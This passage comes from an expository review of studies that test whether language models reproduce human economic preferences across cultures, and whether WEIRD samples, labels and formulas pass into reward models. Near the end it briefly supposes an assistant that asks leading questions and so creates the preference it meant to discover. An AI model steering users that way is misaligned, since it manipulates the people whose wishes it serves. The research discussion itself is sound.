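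Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, ran a broader test of language, using 22 languages and mentioning no country. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one month to three years after that. The larger number was set by a yearly interest rate of 5 to 200 per cent. In each language, the researchers listed the earlier option first in half of the trials, because these models tend to favour whichever option is listed first.

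Language made a large difference. GPT-4 chose the later reward in 29 per cent of runs in Malay and in 4.9 per cent in Russian. Goli and Singh compared two groups of languages. Ten, including German, Mandarin and Japanese, let speakers talk about the future without a special verb form. The others, including English, Spanish and Russian, usually require one. They cite earlier research in which speakers of languages in the first group tended to be more patient.

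To measure patience, Goli and Singh used a yearly discount rate δ. A reward of A that arrives after d months is then worth

V = A/(1 + δ)^(d/12)

The 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4's discount rate ran from 1.72 to 1.95 in the first group of languages and from 1.95 to 2.21 in the second. The model was therefore more patient in the first group, whose speakers are also more patient. At the midpoints, 100 tokens received in a year are worth about 35 tokens today in the first group and 32 in the second.

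Recall of the published finding is unlikely to explain the result, since the prompt didn't mention grammar or culture. But the 13,860 answers cover only 22 languages, and languages in the same group differed widely. When GPT-4 explained its reasoning before choosing, the ranking of languages changed and the intervals for the two groups overlapped. Goli and Singh also ran the test with real currencies in Danish, which belongs to the "patient" group, and English, which belongs to the other. Yet the estimate of δ was 1.29 with Danish kroner and 1.19 with US dollars.

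Those two figures also show how far the model's discount rates were from people's. Two studies of Danes had found rates of 0.28 and 0.25, and studies with US dollars had found rates between 0.04 and 0.30. So 100 kroner received in a year were worth about 44 kroner today to the model and about 79 to Danes. GPT-3.5 did worse, because its choices barely changed between interest rates of 5 and 200 per cent. It largely ignored the size of the reward, so it had no discount rate to compare with people's.

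A researcher who used GPT-4 in 2023 to learn whether Danes are more patient than Russians might have got the right answer, but the model would have been useless for estimating how much interest a Danish bank must pay to attract savers. Both models are now old, and later models give much more patient answers on some questionnaires, so the overall level of patience may have changed more than the pattern across languages.

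### What a country's name adds

Differences between four cities or two groups of languages could easily be due to chance. *Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences* describes a far larger test, a virtual version of the Global Preference Survey with about 70,000 simulated respondents in 74 countries and 42 languages, each matched to a real participant. The prompt, written in the local language, gave that person's age, gender, region, country and self-rated cognitive skills. Eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek then answered the survey's questions on risk, patience, altruism, trust and returning favours and wrongs.

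The researchers found "systematic but modest alignment" with the real answers. Within countries, people whom the models predicted would take more risks tended to say that they did. The correlation between predictions and answers was positive in nearly 99 per cent of model-country combinations for risk-taking and 97 per cent for patience, but only 51 per cent for trust, about what chance would give.

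The correlations were weak, however. On average, a prediction one unit higher went with a human answer only 0.09 units higher. Adjusting for age, gender and cognitive skills lowered that figure to 0.02, while adjusting for country left it at 0.09. So most of what the models got right about individuals was how preferences vary with traits such as age, and very little was how they vary between countries.

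Cultural differences gave a similar result. The researchers split the countries at the median on 15 cultural measures, including Hofstede's individualism score, and checked whether the models matched the survey on which half scored higher on each preference. They matched 58 per cent of the time, where chance would give about 50, and 79 per cent of the time for differences by gender, age and cognitive skills. The models also resembled one another much more closely on demographic differences than on cultural ones, so adding models would not produce a consensus about culture.

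The match was better in richer countries, while a country's population and number of internet users made little difference. This fits the complaint that models represent rich societies best. It fits less well with the simplest version of "WEIRD in, WEIRD out", in which the match depends only on how much training text a country contributes. However, the number of internet users is only a rough measure of that amount.

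The survey is an imperfect benchmark. Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, in *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe*, compared answers to its questions with choices for real money by almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States. Many of the questions predicted those choices, but not always strongly, so noise in the human answers could explain some of the gap between the models and the survey. It doesn't explain why the models did so much better on age and gender than on culture, since both comparisons used the same answers.

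Models respond to a country's name, sometimes strongly. He, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time*, had five recent models decide whether a user should accept money for a 60-minute delay to an appointment. They varied only the user's country, across 193 countries, and raised the offer from $1 to as much as $25 until the model switched from no to yes.

The models set the highest price on Europeans' time, at $12.20 on average, and mostly the lowest on Africans', at $7.50. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, accepted about $6.30 for Europeans and $1.10 for Africans. He and colleagues then looked for national statistics that could explain these prices. For GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a country's mean income accounted for more than 80 per cent of the variation. A national patience score from human studies accounted for less than 30 per cent for every model, and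 even that may partly reflect income, because the most patient countries tend to be rich.

These two models seem to estimate wages from a country's name and then price an hour based on that estimate. That is a reasonable way to value someone's time, but it doesn't show how people in that country choose. The other three models followed income less closely and changed more with the wording. Under one of three versions of the prompt, Mistral-Large-3 required the maximum of $25 in all 193 countries. There are no human answers to the same question, so nobody can say whether $1.10 is too low for a person in Malawi or $6.30 too low for a person in Belgium. The models were also deciding on a user's behalf, and the user might choose differently.

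Such shortcuts would do most harm in simulations of choice anomalies. Income is a sensible guide to how much people value an hour of their time, but a poor guide to whether they refuse unfair offers or keep a mug rather than trade it. Apart from the games with six small societies, the tests of personas and languages described here measured tastes such as caution and patience, not anomalies. A model could learn to make simulated Japanese people patient without reproducing the strength of their status-quo bias.

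### Averages, spread and individuals

Personas have worked best for reproducing differences between groups within a rich country. In the American investment study by Fedyk and colleagues, GPT-4's slant towards young people with high incomes disappeared once the prompts described each respondent's age, gender and income. The virtual preference survey is consistent with this, since the models did best on age and gender.

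A simulation that gets group averages right may still predict individuals' choices poorly. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, a broadly representative sample of Americans and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 read pairs of life stories and chose the life they would prefer. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did, which appears to be a success with individuals.

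But a model can do this without knowing anything about the individual. Suppose that 70 per cent of people prefer life A. Two people picked at random agree with a probability of

0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

while a model that always picks A agrees with a random person 70 per cent of the time. It beats the other person because it always sides with the majority. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.4 knows what Americans prefer on average, and it would come out the same if the model had no idea which Americans belong to the 30 per cent.

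A model that gives one answer for each description also understates how much people's choices vary, because its simulated choosers differ only when their descriptions do. If age, gender and income accounted for 10 per cent of the variance in people's willingness to take risks, a simulation that captured this perfectly would have a standard deviation about 32 per cent (√0.10) of the human one. A researcher who used it to plan an experiment would recruit a tenth of the participants needed.

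Real simulations can have even less spread. In the virtual preference survey, DeepSeek V3 gave every simulated respondent in Botswana the same altruism score. Song and colleagues found that the distribution of human risk aversion had a different shape in each city, with nearly two peaks in some, while the models produced a similar bell curve everywhere. They conclude that the models apply a generic attitude to risk. Their estimates let risk aversion vary only with age, gender, education and income, so both the human and model curves leave out differences between people who share those traits.

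Raising the temperature would only add noise. To show which people are cautious, a prompt must include information about the person beyond demographics, such as earlier choices. Pilli and Nallur could supply some of this only because their participants had already taken part in the experiment.

One proposed remedy is to give personas values as well as a nationality, and to calibrate those values to the population. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* tested this on survey questions in May 2026. But values that make a simulated Egyptian answer questions about religion as real Egyptians do may not lead it to make the offers they would make in an ultimatum game. The simulated Hadza, with their egalitarian refusals, illustrate this problem. Horton and colleagues calibrated their mixtures of personas on choices, but they needed human answers to do so, and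 applying their method to the Yanomami would require first collecting Yanomami choices in the games.

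## What a preference model inherits

A researcher who simulates a population badly gets a wrong prediction, which a later experiment can correct. The same narrow picture of people could do more lasting harm in a preference model, because developers use preference models to train assistants. A model of human choice can predict people's mistakes along with their other choices, but anyone who trains a reward model on those choices must decide which ones reflect what people want and which are mistakes.

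### A refused coin toss

Suppose a person refuses a fair coin toss that wins $6 or loses $4. Perhaps losses weigh heavily with this person, or perhaps the person objects to gambling and would refuse any toss. Without such an objection, the value of the toss depends on the loss-aversion coefficient λ:

V = 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × λ × 4

Two of the differing meta-analytic averages for λ, 1.96 and 1.07, can represent two populations. At λ = 1.96, the toss is worth 3 − 3.92 = −0.92, so loss aversion explains why people refuse it. At λ = 1.07, it is worth 3 − 2.14 = +0.86, so people must refuse it for some other reason, perhaps a real objection to gambling.

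Systems that learn from choices usually allow for random error. Under a common rule, the probability of refusing is 1/(1 + e^V), which is 72 per cent in the first population and 30 per cent in the second. Suppose one person in ten objects to gambling and always refuses. How likely is it that this person is one of them?

| Refusals of the same toss | If λ = 1.96 | If λ = 1.07 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 13% | 27% |
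| Five | 37% | 98% |

A system that applied the second population's λ to someone from the first would soon be almost certain that a merely loss-averse person disapproved of gambling. More data make the error worse, because the system treats each refusal as a separate chance event when all five have the same cause. If the system then made decisions for this person, it would turn down a coin toss that could win $6 or lose $2, which someone with a λ of 1.96 would welcome.

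Even with the right λ, we can't tell whether refusing the toss is a mistake, because the person would make the same choices either way. If losing $4 really hurts this person about as much as winning $8 would please them, refusing is sensible. If the person merely overestimates how much the loss will hurt, refusing is a mistake, and a good adviser would recommend the toss.

### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

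Armstrong and Mindermann prove a general version of this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which specifies how much the person values each outcome, and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They assume an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation.

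Even a perfect model of human choice would not by itself reveal what people want, because any behaviour can be matched to any reward function by some planner, meaning a way of turning wants into choices. A person who refuses a coin-toss bet may want to refuse and be good at getting what they want, may want nothing and act from habit, or may long to gamble and get every decision backwards. The model would fit all three descriptions equally well.

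Armstrong and Mindermann find that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and a short program can build each of the absurd descriptions from the behaviour itself. Reversing both the values and the planner gives a description with the opposite wishes that is about as short as the original. They also conjecture that any sensible account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong every bias is.

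Developers therefore have to add what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. These assumptions can be narrow too. The paper cites research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and other work on cultural differences in intuitions about rationality. People within one culture also disagree. When researchers asked about the Allais paradox, a pair of lottery problems, participants differed over which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A preference model trained on a perfectly representative sample of humanity could still inherit its developers' view of which choices were mistakes.

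### The cost of a wrong account of error

One possible solution is to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a system that attributed the missed deadline to impatience might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing.

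Shah and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated people, some of them short-sighted or overconfident, who moved around a grid towards rewards. To avoid the impossibility result, they assumed either that the researcher knew what the people wanted in some tasks, or that the people were close to optimal. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the network was less accurate at planning than an exact calculation, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning the biases.

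Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured how well a system infers what people want when it is wrong about their biases. They simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and loss aversion, and had a system work out which of 64 reward functions each person had. They penalised the system by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true function. A system that treated all 64 as equally likely would have a penalty of ln 64 = 4.16, while one that was confident in a wrong answer and gave the true function a one-in-a-thousand chance would have a penalty of 6.91. In some cases, a system that treated a biased person as merely prone to random error had a higher penalty than one that treated all 64 functions as equally likely.

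In many cases, a system did much better if it modelled the right kind of bias, even at the wrong strength. A system that models loss aversion with another country's λ may therefore do better than one that leaves it out. But a λ of 1.07 is hardly loss aversion, so using it for people whose λ is 1.96 nearly ignores the bias. Chan and colleagues also found that most biases, when modelled correctly, could make behaviour more informative about what people want, though loss aversion was the one exception in their small random decision problems.

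How much a small error matters depends on the kind of error. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that a tiny error in the model of a person, if deliberately constructed, can make the inferred wishes arbitrarily wrong. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the inferred wishes is at most proportional to the error in the model. If that limit holds for choice anomalies, a narrow sample does little harm where populations are alike and more where they differ greatly, as they do in how they respond to low ultimatum offers.

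A system can also be wrong about which options a person had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) describes a shopper who is in effect unable to judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys the flashy one. A system that doesn't account for this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, it moves towards the opposite of what the person wants. Similarly, a system trained on people with savings could infer impatience when someone takes money today because the rent is due.

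### The language model under the reward model

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, so biases from pretraining could carry over into its scores. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) tests this by having reward models score every token in their vocabulary as a possible answer to a prompt, then sorting the highest- and lowest-scoring words by the values they express. Reward models built on Meta's Llama differed systematically from those built on Google's Gemma. The pretrained models differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave to words.

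Existing reward models also differ in their training data, which could explain such a pattern. The researchers therefore trained their own reward models on different base models, controlling the source and amount of preference data, and the differences remained. This is good evidence that preference training doesn't erase what the base model learned. But the study tested values expressed in words, so it is only weak evidence of how reward models treat gambles or which country's people they resemble.

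Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, did compare countries, though again on opinions. They took 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered, and measured how closely the answers of language models matched each country's before and after post-training. The table shows how much closer Llama 2 was to the United States than to three other countries, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match:

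| Compared with | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The shifts are small but consistent, and other models shifted similarly. Every model was closer to Nigeria than to the United States before post-training and closer to the United States afterwards. The models' closeness to the United States relative to Germany and Australia did not change significantly. Meta did not release the version of Llama 2 between the two stages of post-training, so Ryan and colleagues could not tell whether the example answers or the preference training caused its shift.

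They also tested the Starling reward model directly. They collected 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the model score answers naming each of 181 countries. For the countries included in two Gallup polls, the model's ranking closely matched Americans' opinions, with a rank correlation of .93 for the 2017 poll and .85 for the 2023 poll. The model ranked only Morocco above the United States.

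The assistant trained on these scores ranked countries much as Mistral, the pretrained model it came from, did, and its ranking had little in common with the reward model's. Ryan and colleagues suggest that preference training included no questions about countries, so the scores could not change those answers. The assistant's ranking is not fully comparable with the reward model's, because the researchers based the assistant's on the probability of each sentence, which also depends on how often a country's name appears in text.

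If the explanation is right, the same would hold for gambles. A reward model could encode American attitudes to losses without passing them to the assistant, because no training prompt involved a loss. The assistant would then keep the habits of choice it acquired in pretraining. This fits the finding by Itzhak and colleagues that models with the same pretraining have similar patterns of bias.

The people who compare outputs could add their own biases. *Discipline and Label* (2024) asks what psychology's reliance on WEIRD students implies for the labelling of training data. But labellers aren't necessarily WEIRD. Ryan and colleagues note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on the judgements of mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most later preference datasets came without information about the labellers, so outsiders can't check whose judgements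 they contain.

### Labels and parameters from simulated choosers

The preference judgements often come from a language model. GPT-4 supplied them for three of the four assistants that Ryan and colleagues studied. A developer who uses such judgements replaces human choosers with a simulated one, and any bias in its choices enters the training data.

Liu, Yang and Tam (2025), in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, applied the idea to risk. They had two small models label each of 400 personas, written by a Qwen model, as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. One persona was a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai. Llama labelled 44 per cent of the male personas risk-loving but only 4 per cent of the female personas, and labelled almost 95 per cent of the female personas risk-averse. Liu, Yang and Tam then used labels produced this way to train models.

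For a persona labelled risk-loving, the preferred statement might be about the thrill of placing bets and the rejected one about avoiding risk. The training method, Direct Preference Optimization, needs no separate reward model. It minimises

−ln σ(β[ln(p₁/q₁) − ln(p₂/q₂)])

where p₁ and p₂ are the model's probabilities for the preferred and rejected statements, q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities from a reference copy, β is a scaling factor and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the preferred statement becomes likelier relative to the rejected one. Liu and colleagues report that models trained this way matched the personas' risk preferences better.

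Those risk-preference labels did not come from people making choices. The researchers accepted them because they matched published findings that women and older people are more cautious on average. But the labels exaggerate the modest gap that Fedyk and colleagues found among American investors, and training on them could teach a model to treat almost every woman as cautious. The check by age and gender also did not test whether the label for a man in Dubai matched the preferences of men there.

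Before training, the same two models showed no significant difference in loss aversion by age or gender when they chose between gambles and sure amounts. Llama's loss aversion (λ) was about 0.5 and OLMo's about 1.03. A model's statements about a persona's attitude to risk are therefore a poor guide to how it chooses as that persona.

Simulated choosers can also supply numbers for economic models. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, prompted four models to act as different types of investor and measured eight biases. They count a result as strong when it is within 20 per cent of a human benchmark, and they report strong results for four biases:

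| Bias | "Rational" prompt | Biased prompt | Human benchmark | Biased prompt above benchmark by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion (λ) | 1.12 | 3.00 | 2.25 | 33% |
| Following the crowd | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 29% |
| Expecting trends to continue | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 47% |
| Anchoring on an arbitrary number | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 56% |

None of these values is within 20 per cent of its benchmark. For the first three biases, the benchmark lies between the values from the two prompts, so some intermediate prompt might match it. For anchoring, both values are too high.

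The benchmark for loss aversion matters even more. Yee and Koh chose 2.25 from well-known studies and concluded that models are closer to rational than people are. If they had used the lower meta-analytic estimate of 1.07, the "rational" investor with a λ of 1.12 would have been within 5 per cent of the human value, and the loss-averse one nearly three times too high. Calibration makes the result depend on who supplied the benchmark, as it does with the persona mixtures of Horton and colleagues.

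Yee and Koh then put one of their parameters, the tendency to expect trends to continue, into a simulated market. If a price has risen from 100 to 110, a trader with the models' value of 0.88 expects it to reach 118.8, and a trader with the human value of 0.60 expects 116. With either value, price rises tended to continue for some months and then reverse, as they did in American stock prices from 1965 to 1989. The correlation between returns in nearby months was 0.18 with the models' value, 0.12 with the human value and 0.14 in the real market. The parameter can therefore produce a realistic pattern, but the human value came slightly closer to the real correlation, and the real market was American.

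### Choice data from people

Training on real choices avoids these problems but raises the question of who made them. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest example, Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains more than 10 million choices by 60,092 participants in 160 psychology experiments, written out as text. Centaur was trained to predict only the words that recorded participants' responses, not the experiments' instructions.

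Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. The average penalty per response, calculated as a negative logarithm as in pretraining, was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. Centaur therefore typically assigned a probability of about 64 per cent to a participant's actual response, compared with 56 to 57 per cent for the others. Centaur also predicted choices well in several experiments unlike those in its training data.

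Centaur also reproduced some of the differences between people. In one learning task, some human participants plan ahead, others repeat choices that were rewarded before, and many do some of both. Simulated runs of Centaur showed the same range, a clear improvement over simulations whose answers cluster around one typical response.

Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards WEIRD participants, although it includes some cross-cultural studies. They also hope to add information about individual participants, such as age and social position, of which the dataset contains little. Centaur may also have inherited something from Llama, since training left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added new ones amounting to only 0.15 per cent of their number.

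Testing on held-out participants can't reveal this kind of narrowness, because they come from the same samples. In the coin-toss example, suppose 95 per cent of participants come from the population that refuses the toss 72 per cent of the time, and 5 per cent from the one that refuses it 30 per cent of the time. A model that can't tell the two populations apart does best by predicting refusal with a probability of about 69 per cent. Its average penalty is 0.62, barely above the 0.60 it would get if it knew each person's population. For the smaller group, however, its penalty is 0.94, worse than the 0.69 it would get by giving each choice a probability of 50 per cent.

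Centaur has one advantage over the model in this example because its input includes a participant's earlier choices in the same session, so it can adjust its predictions. It is unclear how much this helps with unfamiliar populations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) raises a further doubt, that hidden regularities in Psych-101 may account for part of Centaur's success. If some of those regularities come from how particular laboratories design their tasks, a high score would be weaker evidence about how people in any population choose.

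A newer model makes more use of individual differences. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete several of twelve tasks, including gambles, choices about waiting and the ultimatum game. They trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from that person's choices in another. It predicted better than a version of Centaur, and the improvement depended on giving it earlier choices from the same person.

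The model was modestly better than two comparison models at predicting choices about risk and delay from a different kind of task. Its average penalty was 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the Centaur version, which was not trained for such predictions, and 0.74 for an ordinary Qwen model with no training on human choices.

All participants lived in the United States and were fluent in English. A model like this could adapt to an unusual person, but it learns from Americans what one choice implies about another. Suppose Americans who take risky gambles also tend to accept low offers in the ultimatum game. The model would then predict that a risk-taker elsewhere would accept them too, even where people accept or refuse low offers for reasons unrelated to risk.

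### A formula in the training objective

Even a developer who used no choice data could introduce assumptions about how people choose through a formula. For example, the training method Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) takes its value function from prospect theory. Any numbers in such a formula have to come from some group of people or from the developer's judgement.

The shape of the formula also matters. To simulate loss-averse people, Chan and colleagues valued a gain of x at ln(1 + x) and a loss of x at −c ln(1 + x), where c is the strength of loss aversion. The toss that wins $6 or loses $4 is then worth nothing when

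c = ln 7 / ln 5 = 1.21

Under the straight-line formula used earlier, the toss has a value of zero at λ = 1.5. A person with a coefficient of 1.3 would accept it under one formula and refuse it under the other. A developer who copies a coefficient from a study that used a different formula therefore introduces an error unrelated to culture.

People also may not weigh a bad chatbot answer against a good one the way they weigh losses against gains in gambles. These are reasons to check a formula against the users it is meant to describe, but they don't show that any assistant trained with KTO has a Western attitude to losses.

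### What feedback from users could correct

The case against worrying about all this is that a preference model need not keep its starting assumptions. Suppose a system expects λ to average 1.96 across people, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It then serves a user whose λ is 1.07, and each set of choices gives an estimate with a typical error of 0.8. If those estimates average 1.07, the system's best estimate after n of them is

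(1.96/0.5² + n × 1.07/0.8²) / (1/0.5² + n/0.8²)

which is 1.71 after one set, 1.25 after ten and 1.11 after fifty. With enough feedback, the starting value hardly matters. The system can also learn to tell loss aversion from an objection to gambling by offering better tosses, because only someone with the objection will refuse a toss that wins $6 and loses $1.

This works only if users make choices that reveal their attitude to losses. Most people ask an assistant to draft a letter or fix some code, and many reward models never score a gamble. That limits the harm, since an unrealistic λ has no effect on a letter. But when a user does ask whether to insure a phone or sell a falling stock, the system may have received no relevant feedback and will rely on what it learned before.

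Feedback also can't show whether a user's loss aversion is a mistake. The system could ask the user, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's judgements of their own values change with details as trivial as question order. An assistant that asks leading questions could create the preference it was trying to discover.

### Testing for errors that grow with cultural distance

None of the studies described here measures whether a preference model predicts choices less accurately for users who are culturally further from the people in its training data. The claim that the model inherits those people's choice anomalies is therefore an inference from the samples, the labels and the slant in opinions.

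The test would be fairly simple. Researchers would give a model such as Centaur the same choice tasks that people had completed in many countries, and calculate its average penalty L in each. A high penalty alone would not show a cultural slant, because people in some countries may answer less consistently and be harder for any model to predict. A better measure for country c is

excess error = L_c − L*_c

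where L*_c is the penalty of the same model after training on other participants from that country. If the excess error rose with cultural distance from the United States, the model would have inherited a narrow picture of choice. If it stayed flat, the WEIRD sample would matter little for those tasks.

The 61-country study of waiting for money has suitable data, but researchers would first have to check that it is not one of the cross-cultural studies in Psych-101. They would also need to add less-educated participants, whom its online recruitment tended to miss.
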